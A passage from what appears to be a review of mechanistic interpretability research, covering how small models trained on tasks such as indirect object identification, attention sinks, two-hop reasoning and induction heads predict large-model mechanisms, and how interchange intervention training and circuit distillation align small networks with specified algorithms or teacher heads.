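The network depends heavily on the first layer for its queries and values, but much less for its keys. Guessing between the two names would get about 30 sequences right, so an accuracy near zero means that the ablation drove the network to wrong answers as well as removing useful information. The drop therefore overstates how much of the answer the queries carry.

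All the accuracy figures come from inputs the networks saw many times in training, because every batch contained all 60 possible sequences. A perfect score therefore shows that two heads can fit these 60 answers, but not that they can handle unseen inputs. Memorisation is a real possibility, since the attention matrices contain 256 weights and each sequence requires only a choice between two names. Keeping a few pairs of names out of training would have been an easy way to test for it. Adhikari also used only the six-token format, not longer or more varied sentences.

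### Why two heads are enough

The two-head network is very accurate on its own task, but it can't be using GPT-2 small's mechanism. GPT-2 small detects the repeated name, passes that information on and then copies the other name, and each step needs the output of the one before. The two-head network has only one layer, so its heads can't use each other's output and it must reach the answer in fewer steps. Equal accuracy is therefore not evidence that two models use the same mechanism. This is true even among large models, since *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) notes that different families of pretrained models perform IOI with different attention patterns.

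Adhikari argues that broad training makes circuits more complicated, while a network that learns only IOI can use a simpler one. In a related point, Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant components, but that components can look redundant when researchers examine only one of the tasks those components perform. However, they attribute the backup name movers in their circuit to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to develop substitutes.

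The symbolic task may also no longer require the extra steps. In Adhikari's sequences, the third name is always the repeated one, so a network can find the correct name by adding the first two names and subtracting the third, without comparing names or detecting a repetition. This method wouldn't work reliably for GPT-2 small, because names appear at different places in different sentences and often don't repeat at all. Its extra steps may therefore be part of the solution to a harder problem.

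Gao and Gao's small networks provide some evidence for this second explanation. Like Adhikari's, they learned a single synthetic task, and they developed a gate only when the training data made one useful. In the four networks with a gate, the average log-probability advantage of the correct label was about 9 on prompts with a repeated label and about 2 on prompts without, whereas in the earlier networks it was around 9 or 10 on both. When Gao and Gao altered the internal signal in two of the gated networks to make a prompt with a repeated label resemble one without, the advantage dropped from 9 to about 1. The architecture was the same throughout, so at least this part of a large model's circuit can arise without broad training.

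The same experiment shows that some differences have another cause. One of the large models uses about ninety heads to look up labels, while the small networks use one or two. Gao and Gao attribute this to output strength. Each head in the large model can raise an answer's score only slightly, so many have to work together, whereas one head in the small network is strong enough alone.

Researchers could separately test the two main explanations for the shorter route on IOI. They could train a small, deeper network only on IOI, but with longer sentences in which the names vary in position and a third name sometimes appears. If it developed steps like those of GPT-2 small, the simplicity of Adhikari's task would be the likely reason for the shorter route. To test the other explanation, they could keep the six-token sequences and train the network on several other tasks at the same time. Adhikari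 did neither, and leaves open how complex the sentences must become before two heads are no longer enough.

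## Small models whose predictions were checked in the large model

Adhikari's two-head network is weak evidence about GPT-2 small because nobody used it to predict anything about that model. In a stronger design, researchers train a small model that shows some puzzling behaviour of large models, work out how the small model produces it, and then test a prediction derived from that mechanism in a large model.

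Researchers have tested predictions from small models in a language model for two phenomena: attention sinks, and the failure of two-hop reasoning when a prompt contains distractions. Work on the sudden appearance of induction heads has explained small networks in more detail, but researchers tested its predictions mostly in other small networks.

### Attention sinks

In many heads of a language model, the first token receives most of the attention, whatever that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes how the sink's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens, while its residual stream vector is much larger in most layers. These extremes cause practical problems, for instance when engineers compress a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits.

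Guo and colleagues made up a task with a vocabulary of 64 characters to study attention sinks in a small model. The next character usually depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare's text. Three characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one before the trigger, so "a" then "t" is followed by another "a". The smallest model they trained had a single layer, made up of one attention head and one MLP.

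In this model, the MLP layer predicted the ordinary characters, which required only the current character, and the head handled predictions after triggers. When the researchers set the head's output to zero, the ordinary predictions were unaffected, but the predictions after triggers became worse than random guessing. At a trigger, the head attended to the character before it. Everywhere else, it attended to the start token, whose value vector had shrunk so much that the head added almost nothing. Guo and colleagues call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

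A dormant head still has to attend to something, because its attention shares must add up to one. A simplified version of the model shows why the start token takes on this role. At an ordinary character, the model's logits are

$$\log p + \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}\,v + \frac{1}{e^{s}+n}\,u$$

where $p$ contains the correct probabilities for the next character, $s$ is the start token's attention score, $v$ is its value vector, $n$ is the number of other tokens, and $u$ is the sum of their value vectors. The first term, which comes from the MLP layer, is already correct, so the other two can only do harm. Raising $s$ shrinks the last term but gives more weight to $v$. Training therefore makes $v$ more uniform across characters, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. With random initial weights, this also makes $v$ small. A small, uniform $v$ in turn makes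 the start token a better place for unwanted attention, which pushes $s$ higher. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

They also derived how fast the score should grow. Once $s$ is large, the unwanted attention is roughly proportional to $e^{-s}$. The loss depends on the square of the resulting error, so the pressure to raise $s$ further falls as $e^{-2s}$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto e^{-2s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

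The score therefore keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The theory doesn't prove that a sink has to form, because the simplified model can settle at any value of $s$ if $v$ cancels the leftover error. However, the trained models ended up with large scores.

The oversized residual vectors appeared only in models with at least three layers. They grew linearly during training with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, and disappeared when the researchers used plain stochastic gradient descent.

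If sinks mark dormant heads, the same head should form a sink on some texts and not on others. Guo and colleagues then found such a head in a large model, in layer 16 of Meta's language model Llama 2-7B. It attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but not on computer code. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but hardly affected its predictions on Wikipedia.

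They used OLMo-7B to test their predictions about training. Its developers published checkpoints from many points in its training. The table gives their own summary of how well the theory, the small models and the language model agree.

| Property of the sink token | Theory | Small models | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score grows logarithmically | yes | yes | inconclusive |
| Value vector shrinks | yes | yes | yes |
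| Residual vector grows linearly | inconclusive | yes | yes |
| Other tokens all give it nearly the same score | yes | yes | yes |

The last property is the most impressive because, according to Guo and colleagues, nobody had reported it before. They added each of 128 random tokens to the end of a short text and recorded the attention scores from that final token. The scores varied much less for the sink tokens than for the other tokens. However, the results on training come from one layer of OLMo and one text, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold."

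The theory also implies that sinks should disappear if a head can attend to nothing. Guo and colleagues replaced the softmax function, which makes a head's shares of attention add up to one, with a function that can set them all to zero. The small model learned the task without developing a sink. They did not try this in a language model, which they would have had to train from scratch. They cite a concurrent study by Gu and colleagues, who replaced softmax with another function that lacks this constraint and found no sinks in language models of up to a billion parameters.

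Later evidence is mixed. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three language models that use about a billion parameters per token. In the two models trained on DCLM, a web dataset, induction heads formed first, and sinks became common only after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens. One model had induction heads after 23 billion tokens, but it took 264 billion for half its heads to become sinks. This order fits the small model, in which attention to the start token began to rise as the head was learning to copy. Xu also found that some early induction heads later became sinks, and that removing them then no longer hurt the model's performance on induction, as expected of dormant heads.

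Xu found no sinks in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint, while Guo and colleagues' smallest model has a sink in its only layer. Xu counted a head only if its attention to the first token was at least 30 times a baseline, so the count could have missed weaker sinks. Alternatively, heads in early layers may rarely be idle. Earlier researchers found that the heads in the first two layers of Llama 2-7B attend mainly to recent tokens, which may be useful on almost any text. The small model explains what an idle head does, but it can't be used to predict which heads in a large network will be idle.

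### Two-hop reasoning among distractors

A language model has to combine two statements to complete "Ann is the mother of Beth. Beth is the mother of Cara. Therefore, Ann is the grandmother of" with "Cara". *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from the same Berkeley group, tested the effect of adding to the prompt that Dora is the mother of Emma and Emma is the mother of Fay. The probability that Llama 2-7B gave to "Cara" fell by half, and "Fay" became about equally likely.

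The researchers turned this into a symbolic task, with a single symbol for each name and no other words. Each sequence contains five chains like the one from Ann to Cara. The statements from different chains are mixed together, but the first statement of a chain always comes before the second. The sequence ends with the first symbol of one of the chains, and the network has to output the last symbol of that chain. The network has three layers with one attention head each. It also has MLP layers, but skipping them hardly changed its accuracy.

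Over about the first 400 training steps, the network learned to guess among the five chain ends. Around step 800, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Guo and colleagues worked out how it operated before and after this jump.

Even to guess, the network must distinguish Cara and Fay, who are at the ends of chains, from Beth and Emma, who are in the middle. All four names come second in some statement, but Beth and Emma also come first in another. In the network's second layer, each name that comes second collects all the earlier names that come first. In the third layer, the final symbol attends equally to all the names that come second. Each of these names raises its own score and lowers the scores of the names it has collected. For Beth and Emma, the two effects cancel, leaving Cara and Fay with equal scores.

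After the jump, the network follows the chain. In the first layer, each second name stores the first name of its statement, so Beth stores Ann and Cara stores Beth. In the second layer, the final "Ann" attends to the name that has stored Ann and copies Beth. In the third layer, it uses Beth in the same way to find Cara. Guo and colleagues call this a sequential query.

An earlier theoretical paper proposed a different mechanism, which Guo and colleagues call the double induction head. In that mechanism, the network first looks up Beth from Cara's position and stores Ann there, so the final "Ann" can be matched to Cara directly. The trained network used the sequential query, even though the double induction head needs fewer layers for long chains. The double induction head's layer count grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, while the sequential query needs another layer for every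 step.

To explain the jump, Guo and colleagues reduced the network to three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, one for the strength of each layer's lookup. The layers' attention shares are then

$$w_1 = S(a), \qquad w_2 = S(b\,w_1), \qquad w_3 = S(c\,w_1 w_2), \qquad S(x) = \frac{e^x}{e^x + m}$$

where $m$ stands for the number of competing tokens, which differs between layers. The loss depends only on $w_3$. At first $w_1$ and $w_2$ are tiny, so changing $c$ has almost no effect, and $a$ and $b$ matter little until the later lookups work. In a simulation, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then dropped suddenly as all three numbers rose together. The jump therefore doesn't depend on the network having learned to guess first. Guo and colleagues also conclude that guessing caused the slow early improvement, but the simulation is weaker evidence for this, because it left out every strategy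 except the sequential query.

The researchers interpreted Llama 2-7B as being at the guessing stage. If so, a little training should move it on to the sequential query, which works with any number of distracting chains. They therefore predicted that training on prompts with only one distracting chain would teach Llama to ignore several. Before fine-tuning, its answers were close to uniform guesses. After fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, it gave the right answer a high probability with up to four distracting chains.

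This prediction could easily have failed, since Llama might have learned a rule that works only for two chains. The result shows that Llama learned something general, but not that it learned the sequential query, because a model with a double induction head or any other general method of following the chain would pass the same test. Guo and colleagues predicted an abrupt change of mechanism, but for Llama they compared only the outputs before and after fine-tuning.

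Activation patching could distinguish the two mechanisms. In the sequential query, the activations at the final "Ann" represent Beth through the middle layers, so replacing Beth with Emma there should change the answer from Cara to Fay. In a double induction head, the final position never represents the middle name, so there would be nothing to replace.

Results from other models of similar size are less consistent. With one distracting chain, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-7B behaved much like Llama 2-7B. With more chains, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave the correct answer a higher probability than the distractors, while OLMo gave it a lower one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models are close to the jump. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it doesn't explain why OLMo did worse than guessing. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so later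 models may not fail in this way.

The small model also covers only facts given in the prompt. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) warned that simplified set-ups may not represent what modern language models can do. A language model often has to combine facts it learned in training, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models retrieved the middle fact correctly but often did not use it in later layers. The guessing mechanism doesn't explain that failure, because a network that is guessing never singles out the middle name.

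### The sudden appearance of induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models get better at using earlier text quite suddenly, at about the point in training when their induction heads form. Barez and colleagues note that ablation in small attention-only models confirmed that the heads contribute to this ability. Also in 2022, Chan and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer was more likely to learn from its context when its training data had certain properties common in language, such as a large number of rare items.

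*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced both findings in a network with two single-head attention layers and a small classifier. Each sequence contains eight labelled items, and the network must predict the label of a ninth. The items belong to many classes, and each class has one of 32 labels. The network can memorise the label of every class, or it can find an earlier item of the same class and copy its label, as an induction head does. More classes, more variation within each class and more repetition within a sequence favoured copying, as Chan and colleagues had found.

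The network's accuracy rose slowly at first, then abruptly. In the slow phase, it learned to guess one of the eight labels in the sequence, which raised the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Reddy replaced the two attention layers with two adjustable numbers, one for how strongly each label attends to the item before it and one for how strongly the final item attends to a matching label. With the classifier attached, this reduced model still showed the abrupt rise and all the effects of the training data.

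A further simplification describes the classifier by one number too. Call the strength of attention to the previous item $a$, the strength of matching $b$, and the classifier's ability to read the copied label $c$. For $N$ labels in the sequence and $L$ labels overall, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}\,c, \qquad z' = \frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}\,c, \qquad y = b\,\frac{e^a}{e^a+N}$$

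Here $z$ measures how far the correct label is ahead of the others in the sequence, and $z'$ how far it is ahead of the labels that don't appear there. If all three strengths start at zero, small changes to $a$ or $b$ have no effect on the loss. Only $c$ can improve, and the slope of the loss with respect to it is

$$-\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)}$$

When eight of the 32 labels appear in the sequence, the slope is about −0.04. The classifier slowly learns to read labels, which makes matching useful. The network then learns matching and attention to the previous item in quick succession. The guessing phase therefore helps the induction head form.

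If every label appears in every sequence, then $L = N$ and the slope is zero. Guessing among the labels in the sequence no longer helps, so the network has nothing to learn first. Reddy predicted that it would often fail to form an induction head. In the reduced model, only two of six runs succeeded when $L = N$. The full two-layer network also learned reliably only when there were more labels than the sequence contained.

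The prediction about this surprising case was correct, but the larger model was still a two-layer network. The test would be hard to repeat in a language model trained on ordinary text, because the model's vocabulary nearly always contains tokens missing from the prompt. Reddy acknowledges that larger models may use other mechanisms.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the jump in accuracy by interfering with training. Their two-layer attention-only network was given two labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a third image from one of the same two classes. For a long time its accuracy was 50%, equivalent to guessing between the two labels, and then it rose abruptly to 99.99%.

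Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. From the first training step, they fixed part of the network's computation at the values it would have in a finished induction circuit, and let the rest learn. When the network had to learn only how to copy the label to the output, its loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. The result was roughly the same when it had to learn only the matching step. The jump returned when it had to learn several steps together. They conclude that three parts interact to produce the jump: the previous-token head in the first layer, the matching step, and the copying of the label. While all three are weak, improving one alone barely lowers the loss, as with the three lookups in the two-hop network.

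Clamping also let them trace the effects of the data. More image classes slowed the learning of the matching step but not of the copying step, while more labels did the opposite. From this, Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in a language model, because there are more tokens to copy. They did not test this. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found the same trend in small transformers that had to recall pairs of symbols. The length of the plateau followed

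$$T = 0.55 \, N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79} \, N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ is the number of pairs in the sequence. Doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it almost five times as long. A test in language models would require training several that differ only in vocabulary, and changing the vocabulary also changes how much text fits into each sequence.

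Singh and colleagues also found redundant heads, which had already been seen in large models. Several of their network's eight second-layer heads became induction heads. The strongest achieved about 98% accuracy alone, and the others together did equally well without it. Wang and colleagues thought dropout was responsible for the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, but Singh and colleagues hadn't used dropout, so redundant heads can evidently form without it, at least in a small network. With only one second-layer head throughout training, the network still learned the task, but more slowly.

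In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), a small network trained on a harder task formed three circuits in succession. The first ignored the context, the second used only the context's labels and reached about 75% accuracy, and the third also used the items and reached 100%. Like the networks of Reddy and of Singh and colleagues, this one narrowed down the possible answers before it could identify the right one. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies only the first layer's copying step. With softmax attention, it finds a sharp transition as the number of training examples increases. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the later part of the improvement is gradual. An abrupt change may therefore not always require several interacting parts, although a sharp change as the amount of data increases isn't the same as a jump during training.

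The small networks may explain why induction heads appear suddenly, but Xu's results from language models suggest that they may not explain which heads a large model eventually relies on. In all three of Xu's models, induction heads formed within roughly the first 2% of training, but the set of induction heads kept changing afterwards. Only about a third of the heads found in either the early or the final set were in both. In the network of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, the first induction head to emerge was also the strongest at the end.

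### From modular addition to arithmetic in language models

Research on arithmetic took a looser route from small to large. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The main network had one layer and added numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. It learned to represent each number as an angle and to add two numbers by adding their angles. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the score of a possible answer $q$ is roughly a sum of cosines,

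$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(x+y-q)}{113}\right)$$

over a few frequencies $k$. Every term equals 1 when $q$ is the right answer, and for any other answer at least some of the terms are smaller. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and by ablating individual frequencies. They also showed that the network's sudden improvement on unseen sums, known as grokking, followed a gradual build-up of this algorithm while the network still relied on memorised answers.

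Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) later reported that language models use a related trigonometric algorithm for addition. The small network had given researchers a good idea of what to look for, since few people would otherwise expect a language model to add with angles. But a language model may not use the same mechanism as the small network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits even for the same modular task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how these angles arise from random initial weights, but for two-layer networks without attention. A language model also has to add ordinary numbers, which don't wrap around, and do many other things with the same weights.

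### How much a confirmed prediction proves

A successful prediction supports a mechanism only to the extent that it would have been unlikely without it. Bayes' rule expresses this as a ratio. For a mechanism $H$ and a result $E$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose Llama would generalise to more distractors with a probability of 90% if it had learned the sequential query, and 80% if it had learned some other way to follow the chain. Observing that generalisation would raise the odds of the sequential query by a factor of only about 1.1. Suppose also that nearly identical scores for the sink token have a probability of 90% if mutual reinforcement is right and 20% if it is wrong. Observing them would raise the odds of mutual reinforcement by a factor of 4.5. These probabilities are invented,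 but they show why confirming a specific and unexpected prediction is stronger evidence for a mechanism than confirming one that several mechanisms share.

The head in Llama 2-7B that is active on code has the same problem. It supports the idea that sinks mark idle heads, but other researchers had already suggested that models dump unneeded attention on certain tokens, and we would also expect such heads if they were right. The OLMo measurements are better evidence for mutual reinforcement in particular, because they track how the sink's score and value vector change during training.

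Researchers also choose which predictions to test, where to test them and which results to publish. Guo, Pai and colleagues chose the head in Llama because the conditions that activate it are easy to interpret. They report that many other heads also depend on context, but one clear example can't show what share of sinks the account explains. If a mechanism were wrong but each prediction still had a 20% chance of succeeding, a team that tested 20 predictions would get about four successes, and a paper reporting only those four would look convincing. There is no sign that this happened here, and the attention-sink paper lists its inconclusive results with its successful ones. But none of these papers mentions registering its predictions in advance, so readers can't tell how many others the researchers considered.

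The choice also depends on how much compute a test needs. Zeroing a head or fine-tuning an existing model takes little, whereas changing the attention function or the vocabulary means training a new model. A small model's predictions about training are often its most distinctive, but they are also the ones researchers are least likely to test at full size. As a compromise, Guo, Pai and colleagues propose training a model the size of GPT-2 without sinks to see whether it performs any better.

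## Small models trained to match the original's internal steps

Training a small network on a task does not determine which mechanism it learns. Adhikari's two-head network solved a version of IOI in fewer steps than GPT-2 small takes, and nothing in its training discouraged the shortcut. Researchers can discourage shortcuts by including the mechanism in the training objective, so that the network is penalised when it reaches the right answer by the wrong steps. The intended steps can come from a written algorithm or from the activations of a larger model.

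### Interchange interventions

An objective like this needs a measure of whether a network follows given steps. The usual measure is the interchange intervention, which compares the result of activation patching with an algorithm's prediction.

Suppose a network is meant to add three numbers, a, b and c, by first adding a and b. A researcher picks the activation that should hold a + b. She runs the network on a source input (4, 7, 5) and saves that activation. Then she runs the network on a base input (1, 2, 3) and overwrites the same activation with the saved one. If the activation holds a + b, this replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 7, so the network should output 11 + 3 = 14. A different output suggests that the activation holds something else.

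| Network's answer after the swap | What the activation seems to hold |
|---|---|
| 14 | a + b, as specified |
| 6 | nothing the network uses |
| 9 | only a |
| 11 | only b |
| 16 | the whole sum |

All five networks could add perfectly on ordinary inputs, so their outputs alone wouldn't tell them apart.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn this test into a score. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree:

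$$\frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{IntInv}(A,b,s,V) = \mathrm{IntInv}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of inputs, $A$ is the algorithm and $N$ is the network. $V$ is one of the algorithm's variables, such as a + b, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network that should hold it. $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output for base input $b$ when that part is set to the value it has on source input $s$. Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and a million base-source pairs, so researchers usually test a sample.

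A tiny network from the same paper shows how the score can fall short when behaviour is perfect. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs. According to the algorithm, $h_1$ should carry the first input and $h_2$ the second. But the two main weights add up to only 0.95, and the network passes the threshold because each unit also picks up a little of the other input.

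If the base is (true, true) and $h_1$ comes from the source (true, false), the total is 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00. The network then outputs "false", but the algorithm outputs "true". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, for a score of 81.25%. One training step on a failed swap raised the main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowered the threshold slightly. After that step, the network matched the algorithm on all 32 swaps.

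### Training on the swaps

That training step is an example of interchange intervention training. The network runs with a swapped activation, and the algorithm's answer to the same swap serves as the correct output:

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(A,b,s,V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\big)$$

In the addition example, the network would have to output 14 for the swapped run. The copied activation came from the source run, so gradient descent adjusts both the weights that produced it and the weights that use it. If this loss reaches zero on every pair, the network's output matches the algorithm's on every swap of that variable. Some researchers dispute that zero loss proves the two work alike.

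Geiger and colleagues tried the method on images of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top-left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other three is the answer. A pointer from 0 to 3 selects the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. At each of these three positions, some digits appeared only in the test images. The algorithm has a variable for the digit in each corner, and the researchers aligned each variable with the matching quarter of an early layer in an image-recognition network.

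| Training | Correct answers on test images | Interchange accuracy, training images | Interchange accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus new images made by exchanging corners | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, each corner swapped only with the same corner | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Interchange, swaps between different corners too | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

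In the third row, the network followed the algorithm almost perfectly on its training images but hardly at all on the other images. The method generalised only when the researchers also moved activations between corners, which trained the network to handle digits in places where they never appeared in the training images. Anyone who builds a model this way therefore has to measure interchange accuracy on inputs unlike those in training.

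In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Training on extra examples gave perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy. With interchange training, answer accuracy and interchange accuracy were both close to 100% when the researchers placed the algorithm's variable in layer 6 or later, but accuracy was lower when they placed it in the first few layers. A written algorithm doesn't specify where each step belongs in a network, so the builder has to choose, and a poor choice can make a workable mechanism look unlearnable.

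### Keeping the rest of the network out

Interchange training swaps only the components to which the builder has assigned a step. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the remaining components can still affect the answer. In its example, a network with three components should compute 3x + 2, and the builder assigns the whole calculation to one of them. The other two might add x and −x, which cancel, so the network would still answer correctly and pass every swap of the assigned component. But swapping either of the other two alone would change the answer, so the algorithm wouldn't fully describe the network.

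Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss,

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N,b,s,V')\big)$$

where $V'$ is a component with no assigned step and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input. Swapping such a component should change nothing. A third loss term keeps the network accurate when nobody intervenes.

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to make 86 small transformers with known circuits for testing interpretability methods. For 85 of them, the specification is a program compiled with Tracr. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, whereas the compiled ones usually need one or two, so some heads have no step assigned to them. The new networks' weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than compiled weights do. When they trained the same networks without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often affected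 the answers.

The remaining network performs IOI, and its specification simplifies the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The first step finds the first position of a repeated name, the second uses that position to pass on the name to suppress, and the third raises the scores of all the other names. The network has six layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of width 64. It is a full rebuild because it is small and its specification came from a larger trained model. However, the specification leaves out the induction heads, the backup name movers and the negative name movers. Each step also occupies a whole layer, so no single head has to correspond to a head in GPT-2 small.

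Strict training still allows a component outside the circuit to add the same constant on every input. Swapping in the component's output from another input changes nothing, but setting the output to zero removes the constant. As expected, Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit had an effect under zero ablation but not under swaps or average-value ablation. They concede that the circuits may not describe the models entirely accurately, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

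The method also fails often. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied strict training to 30 further programs. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program on new inputs, leaving eight. The training may have needed more adjustment, so these failures don't prove that the networks were too small. Gupta and colleagues had set the weight of the strictness loss separately for each task, from 0.4 to 10.

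### Matching the heads of a larger model

Interchange training requires an algorithm that a computer can run to supply the correct answer for each swap. Another approach is to train the small model to copy a larger model's activations. This builds on distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, usually from the teacher's outputs alone. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained students to imitate the teacher's outputs and also the heads in one of its circuits.

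Wadhwa and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as the teacher and versions with 1 and 3 billion as the students. The first task was entity tracking. Each prompt describes which object is in which box, then asks what one of the boxes contains. With seven boxes, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.14. The team first fine-tuned the teacher on arithmetic, because earlier researchers had found that this strengthens the circuit for entity tracking.

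They identified the circuit's heads by path patching, then had to decide which teacher head each student head should imitate. They did this by ablation. For a student head $h_s$ and a teacher head $h_t$, they calculated

$$\Delta_s = P_s - P_s^{-h_s}, \qquad \Delta_t = P_s - P_t^{-h_t}$$

where $P_s$ is the student's normal accuracy and the other two terms are each model's accuracy without the head. Each student head imitates the teacher head for which $|\Delta_s - \Delta_t|$ is smallest.

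Both formulas start from the student's accuracy, so it cancels and the rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models equally accurate. If the student normally scores 0.72 and the teacher 0.85, a student head whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.02 would match a teacher head whose removal lowers it by 0.15. Paired heads can therefore differ greatly in importance, and the rule doesn't compare what they do. Wadhwa and colleagues call the rule a heuristic.

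The next problem is to compare activations between heads of different models, whose individual numbers have no common meaning. Wadhwa and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the two heads arrange the same set of prompts. Let $X$ hold the student head's activations at the last token, with one row for each of $m$ prompts, and let $Y$ hold the teacher head's. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then contain a similarity for every pair of prompts. CKA measures how well these two tables agree:

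$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(m-1)^2}$$

The matrix $H$ subtracts averages, and the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ multiplies matching entries of the two centred tables and adds up the results. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating one head's activations or multiplying them by a constant doesn't change it. If each head produced one number per prompt, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two heads' numbers.

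The full training loss combines the task with the match between heads:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - \mathrm{CKA})$$

The task loss rewards the student for giving the teacher's answers, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. Training could change only the heads in the student's circuit, which made up 11 to 15% of its heads.

The second task tested theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. Sarah puts her book in a drawer and leaves, Tom moves it to a shelf, and the model has to say where Sarah thinks it is. The teacher for this task was a Llama 3 model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives accuracies for the 3-billion-parameter student.

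| Training | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Whole student, outputs only | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Circuit heads, outputs only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Circuit heads, outputs and whole-layer CKA | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Circuit heads, outputs and CKA with matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Circuit heads, outputs and CKA with randomly matched heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Teacher | 0.85 | 0.76 |

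On entity tracking, training the student's heads to match the teacher's closed about three-quarters of the gap to the teacher, while training the whole student on the teacher's outputs closed less than half. On theory of mind, most of the gap remained.

Random matching left the student worse than before training, so it is an easy control to beat. Aligning whole layers is a better comparison because it requires no matching of heads. Matching heads did better than aligning layers by 0.03 on entity tracking, but the difference on theory of mind was not statistically significant. The student also did not need the teacher's activations to improve this much. Wadhwa and colleagues report that 3-billion-parameter models fine-tuned directly on the data used to prepare the teachers reached 0.83 and 0.66.

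Accuracy therefore can't establish that the student learned the teacher's mechanism. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether it had in three other ways, running the 1-billion-parameter student on entity-tracking prompts it had not seen in training.

| Check | Before training | Outputs only | Outputs and matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CKA between matched heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention from the last token to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
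| Rank correlation between the causal importance of matched heads | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

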